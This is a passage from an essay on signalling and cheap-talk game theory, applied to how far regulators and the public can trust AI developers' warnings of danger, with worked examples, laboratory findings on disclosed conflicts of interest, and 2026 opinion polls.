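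Suppose that, among developers with fixed habits, one group is suspected of exaggeration: 50 percent warn only when the danger is real, 45 percent always warn and 5 percent never do. A warning from this group raises the probability of danger from 10 percent to 19 percent, and silence lowers it to 1 percent. In a group suspected of concealment, where 5 percent always warn and 45 percent never do, a warning raises the probability of danger to 55 percent and silence lowers it to 5 percent. A regulator that would impose strict rules only if danger were more likely than not can ignore the first group, since nothing those developers say will change its decision. It should listen to the second group, whose developers would rather have no rules. A regulator that would lift existing rules only if the probability fell below 2 percent should listen to the first group, because only that group's silence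 lowers the probability that far.

Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) applied similar reasoning to politics in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* Voters often cannot judge whether a policy suits the circumstances or just suits the politician who proposes it. When a politician backs a policy he is known to dislike, they can infer that the circumstances call for it. Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, was therefore better placed than a dove to convince Americans that opening relations with China was wise.

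Statements against interest are more credible only if listeners know where the speaker stands. Americans knew Nixon's views on communism from his long career, but people disagree about whether AI developers gain or lose from alarm, so listeners cannot be sure which warnings go against the developers' interest. If listeners reward statements that seem to go against the speaker's interest, speakers will also look for statements that only appear to do so.

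The rule is easier to apply to people whose side in the dispute is clear. Sacks argues against Anthropic's proposals, so his acceptance that loss of control is a legitimate worry deserves more weight than his charge that Anthropic exaggerates it.

### Why revealing the bias can make things worse

Requiring developers to reveal which way they are biased could leave regulators worse off. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared requiring experts to disclose their bias with letting them hide it, and found that in many cases both the experts and the people they advise do better when the bias stays hidden.

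Suppose a regulator knows that the size of a developer's bias is 0.05 but thinks it equally likely to be upward or downward. The developer names the response it wants, and the regulator adopts it. If the developer asks for 0.60, the true level is either 0.55 or 0.65, with equal probability, so 0.60 is the regulator's best response. The developer has no reason to exaggerate, because it gets what it asks for, except at the ends of the scale, where it cannot get a response below 0.05 or above 0.95.

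Suppose the law makes the developer reveal that its bias is upward. The developer and regulator can then communicate only through the three vague categories described earlier. The regulator's average squared error rises from 0.0023, when it did not know the direction, to 0.0159, and the developer's average loss rises from 0.0003 to 0.0184. With a bias of 0.3, which is above the limit of 1/4, disclosure ends communication. If the direction stays hidden, the developer's message still reduces the regulator's error from 0.083 to 0.054.

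Hiding the bias can also help when all developers are biased in the same direction but to different degrees. Li and Madarász found that the more biased sender can then communicate more precisely, because the receiver cannot tell which sender's claims to discount more.

These gains depend on how likely the receiver thinks each direction of bias is. In the middle of the scale, the average bias determines how much wider each category is than the one below it. If the regulator thinks an upward bias is 60 percent likely, the average is 0.01, and each category is 0.04 wider than the one below it instead of 0.2 wider. That is still far better than full disclosure. But a regulator who is as certain of the direction as Sacks gains nothing from official silence about it. A developer's commercial interests are also largely public, especially after it has sold shares. Outsiders still cannot see how the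 company weighs those interests against one another and against its beliefs about danger.

The result also changes if the expert can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, a preliminary draft, found that disclosing the bias helps the receiver if the expert is sure to be informed, but does harm if the bias is small and the expert is probably uninformed. In that case, a regulator who knows the bias reads too much into the silence of a developer that has nothing to report.

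### Experiments on disclosed conflicts

Li and Madarász assume that receivers discount advice correctly. Experiments suggest that disclosure can also fail because people do not know how much to discount. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes the best-known test, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers with better information about the jar suggested values to them. In one condition advisers earned whatever the guesser earned, and in two others they earned more if the guess was too high. When advisers had to reveal this conflict, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount enough to make up for it. Disclosure therefore raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the guessers'. A later study with Pittsburgh house prices found the same pattern.

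In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) repeated the test with 97 pairs of people from Pittsburgh. The adviser in each pair knew that 409 dots in a grid of 900 were filled. The partner saw only nine of the 900 dots and earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the truth. The adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

| Average result | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
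|---|---|---|
| Adviser's overstatement (dots) | 29 | 92 |
| Partner's overestimate (dots) | 14 | 100 |
| Adviser's earnings | $3.53 | $6.09 |
| Partner's earnings | $1.37 | $0.65 |

Partners who learned of the conflict said they trusted the advice less, but it misled them more. The drop in their earnings is weaker evidence than the other differences, since chance could plausibly explain it.

Some advisers seem to exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect listeners to discount their advice, as the theory predicts. Admitting the conflict also seems to make advisers feel freer to exploit it. In a follow-up that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it. A developer that opens each warning by admitting its commercial interests might likewise feel that it has done its duty.

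Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers refuse the conflict and take a payment for accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63 percent accepted the conflict; with disclosure, 33 percent did. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 percent. So disclosure improved advice when advisers could refuse the conflict. A developer cannot give up its interest in its own products, and in that respect it resembles the advisers in the first experiment, who could not refuse the conflict.

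The experiments do not test Li and Madarász's theory directly, because the conflict always ran in the same direction and nobody told the partners in the hidden condition that a conflict might exist. Listeners to an AI developer have usually already heard accusations that it is biased, so a formal disclosure would probably change their behaviour less than it changed the partners'.

### Who discounts a biased analyst

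The stock market offers evidence about people who have far more money at stake. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, matched analysts' recommendations with trades on the New York Stock Exchange, mainly from 1994 to 2001. They treated trades below $20,000 as individuals' trades and trades above $50,000 as institutions' trades, and measured whether buyers or sellers were unusually eager in the two days after a recommendation. Only 4.6 percent of recommendations were "sell" or "strong sell". Affiliated analysts, whose banks had helped the company sell its shares or bonds, were even more positive than the others.

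Large traders read every rating as one step worse than its name. They bought after "strong buy", did little after "buy" and sold after "hold", and they discounted favourable ratings further if the analyst was affiliated. Small traders took the ratings literally. They bought after both "strong buy" and "buy", did nothing unusual after "hold", and reacted to favourable ratings the same way whether or not the analyst was affiliated.

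Small traders may not have known which analysts were affiliated, but that would not explain why they failed to discount ratings in general, since anyone who follows recommendations can see that almost none are negative. They also paid no special attention to analysts at firms that never sell shares for companies, whose independence is easy to check. Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that the difference between small and large traders is a problem for Morgan and Stocken's model too, because rational investors with the same doubts about analysts should react to a rating in the same way.

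Investors who followed affiliated analysts' ratings literally would have been 17.8 percent behind the market after a year, compared with 4.5 percent for those who followed unaffiliated analysts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar suggest that institutions do better because they specialise, get frequent feedback and lose clients when they are wrong. Regulators can specialise too, but they get much less feedback. An investor finds out within months whether a "buy" rating was good, whereas a regulator who acts on a danger warning may never find out whether it was true, because strict rules can prevent the accident that would have confirmed it.

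## Babbling equilibria and the cost of discounting every warning

A regulator who has given up on working out developers' motives could ignore every warning. Game theory alone cannot show that this is a mistake, because every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages.

### Why babbling is always possible

Suppose regulators set the same rules whatever developers say. A developer then gains nothing by choosing one message over another, so it may as well talk at random or repeat the same thing every year. If developers do this, their messages carry no information about the danger, and regulators are right to ignore them. Neither side can do better by changing alone, because regulators would ignore a developer that started telling the truth, and a regulator who started listening would learn nothing.

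In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Rabin show that babbling can be an equilibrium even when the two sides want the same thing. In their example, a company wants to give an able worker a demanding job and a less able worker an easy one, and the worker wants that too. She could tell the company how able she is, but there is also an equilibrium in which she babbles and the company ignores what she says.

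In some games babbling is the only equilibrium. This happens when all senders strictly prefer the same response, because they will all send whichever message produces it. The job applicants who all call themselves good workers are an example. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture also covers games in which any gain to one side is an equal loss to the other, where babbling is again the only equilibrium.

Kamada and Siththaranjan (2024), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, give a more general test for cases where the receiver has only two options, such as imposing a precaution or not. Messages can be informative only if both sides want the precaution in some state and neither wants it in another. A developer's warnings could therefore be informative even if it disagrees with regulators about most systems, as long as some systems are so dangerous that even the developer wants strict rules and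 some are so harmless that nobody does. Even then, disagreement over the other systems may still prevent informative communication.

Kamada and Siththaranjan also point out that a receiver does at least as well in any equilibrium as under babbling, because it can always ignore the message. This holds only if receivers interpret messages correctly. In Cai and Wang's main experiment, when the conflict of interest was largest, the students acting as receivers trusted the senders too much and earned less than they would have by ignoring them.

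### Attempts to rule it out

Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium in their example absurd. They argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe what was said. Economists have tried to turn this intuition into a rule for choosing among equilibria.

Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, proposed a rule called neologism-proofness. A neologism is a message that nobody sends in the equilibrium but everybody would understand, such as "our system is among the safest". It is credible if the senders it describes, and no others, would gain from being believed. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no neologism is credible.

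In the earlier example, danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and developers have an upward bias of 0.05. Under babbling, regulators always choose 0.5. Suppose some developers announce that their danger is below 0.267. Regulators who believe them choose the midpoint of that range, 0.133. A developer at exactly 0.267 wants 0.317, which is halfway between 0.133 and 0.5, so it is indifferent between them. Developers below 0.267 prefer 0.133, and those above prefer 0.5. Only developers for whom the announcement is true gain from making it, so it is credible and babbling fails the test.

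The equilibrium with three categories also fails the test. In it, "grave" covers everything from 0.467 up, and regulators respond with 0.733. Only developers above 0.756 would gain by announcing "above 0.756", which would raise the response to 0.878. In this standard example, no equilibrium passes the test when there is more than one, so the test cannot select among them.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, proposed a weaker condition called "no incentive to separate". When the bias is upward, it requires only that a developer whose system is completely harmless do at least as well in the equilibrium as it would if regulators knew the truth. That developer wants an action of 0.05, and regulators who knew the truth would choose 0, which is 0.05 too low. Babbling leads to an action of 0.5 and two categories lead to 0.2, both of which are further from what the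 developer wants than 0 is. Three categories lead to 0.067, which is closer. Only the equilibrium with the most categories passes, and Chen and colleagues prove that this holds generally in the standard model. If the bias is downward, the same reasoning applies to the developer with the most dangerous system, which would rather have regulators know the truth than treat its system as average.

Chen and colleagues defend the condition by adding a few senders who always tell the truth and a few receivers who always believe what they hear. The equilibria that remain satisfy the condition, however few of these people there are, provided that dishonest senders never claim less danger when the danger is greater. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) show in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* that learning converges to the same equilibrium if higher messages go with higher states and each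 side keeps choosing its best response to the other.

The more informative outcome is sometimes the less plausible one, though. If every type of developer prefers to keep regulators uninformed, "we won't tell you" is a credible neologism, and it upsets an equilibrium in which developers reveal everything. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, tested this with two games. In one, both types of sender earned 30 if the receiver acted without information and 20 if it knew the truth. In the other, one type still did better with an uninformed receiver (50 against 20), but the other did better with an informed one (20 against 10). Subjects played the truthful equilibrium more often when it passed Farrell's test, and senders departed from it in roughly the way his theory predicts. This is decent evidence for the reasoning behind the test, although each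 game had only two possible states and three possible actions.

### Babbling is different from a mixture of senders

Critics who say that warnings are just noise could mean either of two things, and ignoring warnings has different consequences in each.

If all developers are babbling, their warnings carry no information, and a regulator loses nothing by ignoring them. The regulator is worse off only compared with a more informative equilibrium, which it cannot reach just by listening more closely, because developers would also have to change how they speak.

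In the mixture described earlier, 50 developers in 100 warn only when the danger is real, whether or not anybody listens. This makes warnings informative, so a regulator that could act on them but ignores them is making a mistake it can correct on its own. The other 50 could in theory cancel the information by warning only when their systems were safe. Half of all developers would then warn whether or not the danger was real, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. But those 50 would have no reason to behave this way, and Chen and colleagues' proviso excludes it.

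### What ignoring a warning costs

In that mixture, a warning raises the probability of danger from 10 percent to 22.9 percent, and silence lowers it to 3.1 percent. How much this information helps a regulator depends on what actions the regulator can take.

Suppose a precaution would prevent the harm entirely and costs a fixed percentage of it. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of danger is higher than that percentage. If it costs 15 percent, a regulator who ignores warnings should never take it, because the probability of danger is only 10 percent. That regulator's average loss is 10 percent of the harm. A regulator who acts on warnings takes the precaution in the 35 percent of cases where a developer warns, at an average cost of 5.25 percent of the harm. It also suffers the harm in the 2 percent of cases where the danger is real and the developer is silent. Its average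 loss is 7.25 percent, so acting on warnings saves 2.75 percent of the harm. A regulator who always knew the truth would lose only 1.5 percent and save 8.5 percent.

The table gives the average loss, as a percentage of the harm, for other costs:

| Cost of precaution | Best policy if ignoring warnings | Loss if ignoring warnings | Loss if acting only after warnings | Loss with perfect knowledge |
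|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always take it | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Always take it | 5.0 | 3.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | Either | 10.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 15 | Never take it | 10.0 | 7.25 | 1.5 |
| 20 | Never take it | 10.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | Never take it | 10.0 | 12.5 | 3.0 |

Listening to warnings helps the regulator most when the precaution costs 10 percent, because the regulator is then undecided. At 30 percent, the regulator loses nothing by ignoring warnings, since even a 22.9 percent probability is too low to justify the precaution. A regulator who acted on them would lose another 2.5 percent. At 2 percent, the precaution is worth taking even when developers are silent.

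How far to discount a warning in practice therefore depends on the cost of acting as well as on trust. Two regulators who agree that the probability of danger is 22.9 percent could both be right if one orders an outside inspection and the other refuses to halt development. The calculation treats a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss as equally bad, so a regulator who is especially averse to irreversible harm should act at lower probabilities than the calculation suggests.

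The value of listening can also disappear well before warnings become uninformative. If 50 more developers who always warn join the original 100, the posterior after a warning is still 15.3 percent, noticeably above the prior. But if the precaution costs 15 percent of the harm, the gain from listening drops from 2.75 percent of the harm to about 0.17 percent.

### Whether the public believes the warnings

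Polls usually ask Americans whether they fear AI, not whether they believe what AI companies say about its dangers. A Politico poll came closest to asking about belief. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Amodei's first essay. About half said AI executives sincerely believe their warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, according to a Turkish report, Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Another 26 percent said the warnings are marketing meant to make AI products look more powerful or important.

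Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that the public is by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying", but the poll question was about sincerity, and someone can think Amodei sincere but wrong, as LeCun did in October. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that, in the same poll, 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. These groups total 63 percent, so at least one American in ten sees a moderate or greater risk without saying the executives are sincere.

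Other polls suggest that many people both fear the technology and distrust the companies. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. It also reports that 69 percent had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown, and that 55 percent thought slowing down would be good, while 13 percent thought it would be bad. The margin of error was 3 points, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*. When CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in a May YouGov survey why companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities said it was to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Nobody asked these respondents why companies warn about AI.

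In March 2026, 55 percent of the 1,397 adults polled by Quinnipiac University said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). By 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share concerned about a threat to human survival at 73 percent. Companies were warning throughout this period, but people were also reading about lost jobs and rogue agents, so these polls of general attitudes cannot show how much the warnings contributed. To find out, a pollster would have to show a company's warning to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves' estimates of the danger.

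### The case for ignoring every warning

The usual argument for ignoring every warning is that AI companies profit from alarm and will therefore raise it whether or not the danger is real, so their warnings carry no information and governments should do nothing in response.

The claim about profit is uncertain. When Anthropic limited access to its Mythos cybersecurity tool because of the danger, Altman called this "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI soon restricted access to its own security tool. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports this and doubts that the marketing works, noting that 57 percent of respondents to an NBC poll in March thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The two companies' behavior is consistent with either a shared sales trick or a shared danger.

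Even if warnings are profitable, companies may still issue them more often when the danger is real, just as the most biased senders in Cai and Wang's experiment made the highest claim more often when it was true. Developers also have information the public lacks. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, point out that the big companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. They also describe why critics see hypocrisy when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. But a company that doesn't act on its own warning may still know that the danger is real.

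Even if the warnings are empty, it doesn't follow that regulators should do nothing. A regulator who ignores a warning should still use the prior probability of harm, which was 10 percent in the example, rather than zero. If a precaution costs 5 percent of the harm, a regulator who ignores all warnings should take it every time. To justify doing nothing, critics have to argue that the prior is very low or that precautions are very expensive, and the companies' motives are not evidence for either.

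A better defence of ignoring warnings is that attention is scarce, and this defence works even if the warnings carry information. Legislators and journalists need time to assess each claim, and in the example listening never saves more than 4.5 percent of the harm, even before counting that time. Most citizens have no decision that depends on a particular warning, so they lose very little by ignoring it.

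Believing warnings also encourages exaggeration, because it makes warning profitable for more developers. The example began with 30 developers who always warn for every 50 who warn selectively. If a precaution costs 15 percent of the harm, acting on warnings stops being worthwhile once there are more than 85 who always warn for every 50 who warn selectively. A regulator known to ignore warnings gives developers no reason to fake them, and the loss of trust that follows false alarms makes its policy look even better.

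But this regulator also gives honest developers no reason to speak. It could discourage fakers while deterring fewer honest developers if it answered warnings only with modest measures, such as an inspection, that would bring a faker little profit. The case for discounting warnings is therefore much stronger when a developer asks in an interview for a ban on its rivals' products than when it asks for inspectors at its own offices.

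## Several dangers, several senders and several audiences

A developer that asks a regulator to inspect its offices, or to ban rivals' products, is making a claim about one danger to one audience. If the developer wants as much alarm as possible whatever the truth, its words about that danger carry no information. That can change if the developer knows about two dangers, if a second informed party speaks, or if investors are also listening.

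### Two dangers

In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh study experts whose wishes do not depend on the facts, such as a salesperson who wants to make a sale whether or not the product is good. They prove that if such an expert has information on at least two subjects, and listeners know what the expert wants, the expert can always make some credible comparison between the subjects.

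Suppose a developer tests its system for cyber danger (helping people attack computer networks) and biological danger (helping them make pathogens). Each danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other. Regulators set their response to each danger equal to their best estimate of it, and the developer wants the sum of the two estimates to be as high as possible. The developer would say that both dangers are grave whatever its tests showed, so regulators learn nothing from that claim.

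But suppose the developer says only which danger is greater. The greater of two such numbers is 2/3 on average and the smaller is 1/3, so "cyber is greater" moves regulators' estimates from 0.5 each to 0.667 for cyber and 0.333 for biology. "Biology is greater" does the reverse. The total is 1 either way, so the developer gains nothing by lying. Regulators' average squared error on each danger falls from 0.0833 to 0.0556.

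The developer can even state the exact gap. If it says the cyber danger is 0.3 higher, the best estimates are 0.65 and 0.35, which still add up to 1. The average error then falls to 0.0417, half its starting value. Regulators cannot learn from this whether both dangers are high or both are low.

A developer that cares twice as much about cyber alarm as about biological alarm, perhaps because it sells cyber defences, would always say that the cyber danger is greater. Regulators who know this can still learn something if the two messages divide the systems differently. In this example, the developer can credibly say "biology" when the biological danger is above 0.177 plus 0.646 times the cyber danger, and "cyber" otherwise. "Biology" leads to estimates of 0.715 for biology and 0.392 for cyber, while "cyber" leads to 0.285 and 0.608. Compared with estimates of 0.5 for both, "cyber" raises the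 cyber estimate by 0.108 and lowers the biological one by 0.215. Because the developer counts cyber twice, these effects cancel, and it gains nothing by overusing "cyber".

Chakraborty and Harbaugh apply the same idea to a political campaign that wants its own candidate to look good and the opponent to look bad. A developer might likewise want its rival's system to look dangerous and its own to look safe. Its claim that the rival's system is more dangerous then carries no information, but a statement about the two systems together can. If the developer says that their combined danger is above average, regulators estimate each system's danger at 0.667, and if it says below average, at 0.333. Either statement moves both estimates by the same amount, so the developer's gain on one offsets its loss on the other. A developer with this motive is therefore more credible about the danger of the whole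 field than about which company is more dangerous.

In these equilibria the developer does equally well with either message, so it has no reason to lie or to tell the truth. Levy and Razin, in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, examine a sender who also cares somewhat about accuracy, like the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model. The symmetrical example still works with such a sender. A developer that wants both estimates to be 0.3 above the truth could reveal nothing about either danger alone, because its bias exceeds 1/4, but it can still report the exact gap between the two.

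Communication is harder when the dangers are linked. Suppose that biological danger is high mainly in the most capable systems. Regulators might expect 0.8 for biology and 0.5 for cyber on hearing "biology is greater", and 0.2 and 0.5 on hearing "cyber is greater". The totals are 1.3 and 0.7, so a strongly biased developer always says "biology". Redrawing the line between the messages can make the totals equal, but then the developer chooses between the messages by accuracy alone, and the systems for which it prefers to say "biology" are generally not the ones on the biological side of the line. In this early version, Levy and Razin concluded that when the conflict is strong enough, informative equilibria exist only by coincidence. Levy and Razin (2007), in *Supplement to "On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk"*, prove the more modest result that a strong conflict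 limits the number of different responses the sender can bring about. The limit depends on how the dangers are linked, and in some cases it is one, which means no communication.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh answer that as the bias grows, the sender's gain from departing from their equilibrium shrinks towards zero, so even a slight dislike of lying could keep the comparison honest. Their result also requires that regulators know roughly how much the developer cares about each danger, although it still holds if there is a small chance that they are wrong.

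### Two senders

Regulators can also consult a second expert. According to Levy and Razin's summary, Krishna and Morgan (2001) showed that this helps with a single danger as long as the two experts are biased in opposite directions.

Suppose a developer with an upward bias of 0.05 names a figure, and a critic with the same information and a downward bias of 0.05 replies. Regulators adopt the developer's figure unless the critic proposes one at least 0.10 lower, in which case they adopt the critic's. If the developer's figure is right, the critic wants a response 0.05 lower, so it would benefit from lowering the figure slightly but not from lowering it by 0.10 or more. Regulators therefore have a reason to believe large corrections and ignore small ones.

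If the true level is 0.50 and the developer says so, the critic cannot do better by objecting. If the developer says 0.55, the critic answers 0.45, which is exactly what it wants, and the developer ends up with a milder response than the truth would have brought. Smaller exaggerations also backfire. The developer therefore does best to report every level above 0.10 exactly, whereas without the critic it could convey only three vague categories. (Below 0.10 the critic has no room to object.)

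If a rival developer with the same upward bias of 0.05 replaces the critic, it has no objection when the first developer says 0.55, because it wants 0.55 too. Regulators could ask the two separately and act on the lower figure, so that neither gains by raising its own figure alone. But if the two companies agree beforehand to add 0.05 each, both get what they want, whereas two experts with opposite biases could not find a lie that suits both.

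Warnings from rival developers can still reinforce each other if their motives are unrelated. In the earlier mixture of developers with fixed habits, one warning raised the probability of danger from 10 percent to 22.9 percent. If a second developer that knows the same facts also warns, and its type is independent of the first one's, the probability rises to 44 percent. If the two are always of the same type, because the same investors or hopes for the same law motivate both, the second warning adds nothing. If one of two independent developers warns and the other stays silent, the probability falls to 7.8 percent, slightly below the original 10 percent.

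Contradictory figures are harder to handle. Suppose the developer reports 0.58 and the critic simultaneously reports 0.50, and regulators know that one of them is telling the truth. If the truth is 0.50, the developer gains from any response between 0.50 and 0.60. If it is 0.58, the critic gains from any response between 0.48 and 0.58. To deter both from lying, regulators would have to respond with 0.48 or less, or 0.60 or more, although neither expert reported such a level. Lai, Lim and Wang (2011), in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, explain that Battaglini objected to full revelation on a single danger because it rests on implausible beliefs of this kind.

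Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that two experts can reveal everything when there are two dangers to report. Regulators ask each expert only about what that expert has no wish to distort. Suppose one developer wants more alarm about both dangers equally, and another wants regulators to worry about cyber instead of biology. Regulators ask the first only for the gap between the two dangers and the second only for their total. The first developer wants to raise the total, but the second's answer fixes it. The first can change only the gap, which it wants regulators to get right. The second can likewise change only the total, which it has no wish to distort.

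This works however biased the two experts are, and it removes Levy and Razin's difficulty with linked dangers, because a report on the gap can no longer change what regulators think about the total. But both experts must know exactly the same facts, as Levy and Razin point out, and they must be biased in different directions. If two rivals both want to raise alarm about both dangers equally, regulators can trust either one on the gap but neither on the total. If one wants more alarm about cyber dangers and the other about biological dangers, regulators should ask each about the other's subject.

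Implausible beliefs can return when the scale has a minimum and a maximum, as Lai and colleagues explain, citing Ambrus and Takahashi. Suppose one developer says that the cyber danger is 0.9 higher than the other danger, and the second developer says that the two add up to 1.8. Both reports cannot be true, because the cyber danger would have to exceed the maximum of 1. Regulators then know that at least one developer misreported, and their response determines whether developers do better by being honest.

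Lai and colleagues tested these ideas with 260 students in Taiwan, each of whom played 50 rounds of one of four games. In the basic game with two senders, a computer chose left or right and up or down, both senders saw the result, and the receiver tried to match it. Neither sender wanted the receiver to get both parts right, but one had an interest in honesty about left and right and the other about up and down. In a second game there was only one sender. A third limited each sender to a single word about its own part, and a fourth also removed the "right and down" state. The table covers rounds 21 to 50:

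| Game | Possible states | Receiver chose correctly | Receiver chose correctly after true messages from both senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sender | 4 | 45% | – |
| Two senders | 4 | 73% | 71% |
| Two senders, one word each | 4 | 81% | 80% |
| Two senders, one word each, one state removed | 3 | 78% | 60% |

Theory predicts that receivers with one sender learn one part and guess the other, so they are right half the time, and that receivers with two senders are always right. By the last two rounds of the basic game, they were right 85 percent of the time. Receivers learned whom to trust on which part, even when the senders' messages conflicted.

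The game with three states was designed to test the implausible beliefs. If one sender says "right" and the other says "down", at least one of them has lied. Honest play is an equilibrium only if receivers then choose "left and up", which contradicts both messages, at least half the time. In the last 30 rounds they never chose it, and split almost evenly between "right and up" and "left and down", each of which fits one of the messages. This made lying profitable in some states, where senders told the truth only about half the time. Even so, 19 of the 44 senders were truthful more than 70 percent of the time when lying was profitable. If regulators respond to contradictory experts as these students did, by believing one or the other more or less at random, they will reward some experts for lying.

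### Two audiences

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) ask when a public statement is more credible than a private one. In their model, the speaker knows which of two states is true, and each of two listeners chooses between two actions. The speaker's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two listeners.

Suppose a developer speaks to investors and a regulator. The table shows, for two kinds of investors, what the developer gains if a listener believes its system is dangerous rather than harmless. The numbers are invented for illustration.

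| Investors' attitude | True state | Gain from investors' belief | Gain from regulator's belief | Total if both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They take danger as a sign of power | Dangerous | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| They take danger as a sign of power | Harmless | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| They fear lawsuits | Dangerous | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| They fear lawsuits | Harmless | −1 | −4 | −5 |

When investors take danger as a sign of power, the developer would always privately tell them that its system is dangerous and tell the regulator that the system is harmless, so neither should believe it. In public it has to tell both the same thing, and its best choice is the truth, since saying "dangerous" brings it +2 if true and −2 if false. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. The effect depends on the two temptations having the right strengths. If a developer with a harmless system gained 5 instead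 of 2 from impressing investors, perhaps because it was about to sell shares, it would call the system dangerous in public too, and its public statements would carry no information.

When investors fear lawsuits, a developer may tell the regulator the truth in private but not in public. The developer gains 1 by admitting a real danger, say because the government then helps to contain it, and loses 4 by inventing one. A public admission would also lose it 3 with investors, so in public it always says "harmless", and nobody learns anything. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and suggest that it explains why letters of recommendation are private. If a public admission lost it only 0.5 with investors, the developer would tell the truth in public, and investors would learn something they could not have learned by talking to it privately.

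A confidential reporting channel therefore gets the regulator the truth if investors would punish an admission of danger, but only reassurance if they would reward one.

Farrell and Gibbons prove that a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest in public, but the result depends on there being only two states. McLean (2008) extended the model to three types of sender in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* and found cases where the sender can inform the listeners in private but can say nothing credible in public. Battaglini and Makarov tested games of this kind in the laboratory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*. Senders conveyed more information when theory allowed an honest equilibrium than when it allowed only babbling, and adding an audience changed how they communicated.

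Even when a public statement would be credible, the developer may prefer not to make one. Suppose investors who take danger as a sign of power will invest unless they are almost sure the system is weak, while the regulator will act only if danger is more likely than not. If the developer says nothing informative, it gets the money and avoids the rules. That is worth 5 if the system is dangerous and 2 if it is harmless, compared with 2 and 0 if it makes a credible public statement. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to refuse to speak in public, though it may be willing to make meaningless statements in private.

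## Reputation when warnings are repeated

In the models so far, the developer speaks once and never again faces regulators who remember what it said. Real developers release one system after another and want regulators to listen each time, so a false warning today can reduce their influence later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a listener who has to decide whether to trust a speaker with uncertain motives. He found that speakers gain by giving accurate information for a while, because it earns trust, and that in some situations they then gain more by exploiting that trust.

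### Spending credibility

Suppose a regulator thinks a developer is equally likely to be a truth-teller, which always reports what it knows, or a biased type, which always wants the strictest rules. The developer reports on two systems, each dangerous with probability one half, and knows whether each is dangerous. Everyone learns the truth about the first system before the developer reports on the second. For each system, the regulator sets the strictness of the rules, from 0 to 1, equal to its estimate of the probability of danger.

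The second system is the last, so a biased developer will warn about it whether or not it is dangerous. If the regulator still thinks the two types of developer are equally likely, it responds to that warning by setting rules at 0.667. If it has caught the developer lying about the first system, it ignores the warning and keeps the rules at 0.5. Getting caught therefore lowers the rules on the second system by 0.167. If the regulator expects the truth, a false warning about the first system raises the rules from 0 to 1, a change six times as large. The biased developer will always tell the truth about the first system only if it cares at least six times as much about the second.

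If it cares less than that, it lies some of the time. Let k be how many times more it cares about the second system. It then warns about a harmless first system with probability (6 − k)/(4 + k/2), and once k is down to 4/3 it always does so:

| How many times more the second system matters | Chance that a biased developer warns about a harmless first system | Regulator's estimate of danger after the first warning |
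|---|---|---|
| 4/3 or less | 100% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 71% |
| 3 | 55% | 79% |
| 4 | 33% | 86% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 100% |

The regulator should therefore believe a developer with a given record less when more depends on the present warning than on later ones. Reputation protects the regulator least when a warning is the developer's largest or its last, and a warning of catastrophe may be both. A developer that asks for a law to settle the matter for good has little reason to save its credibility for afterwards.

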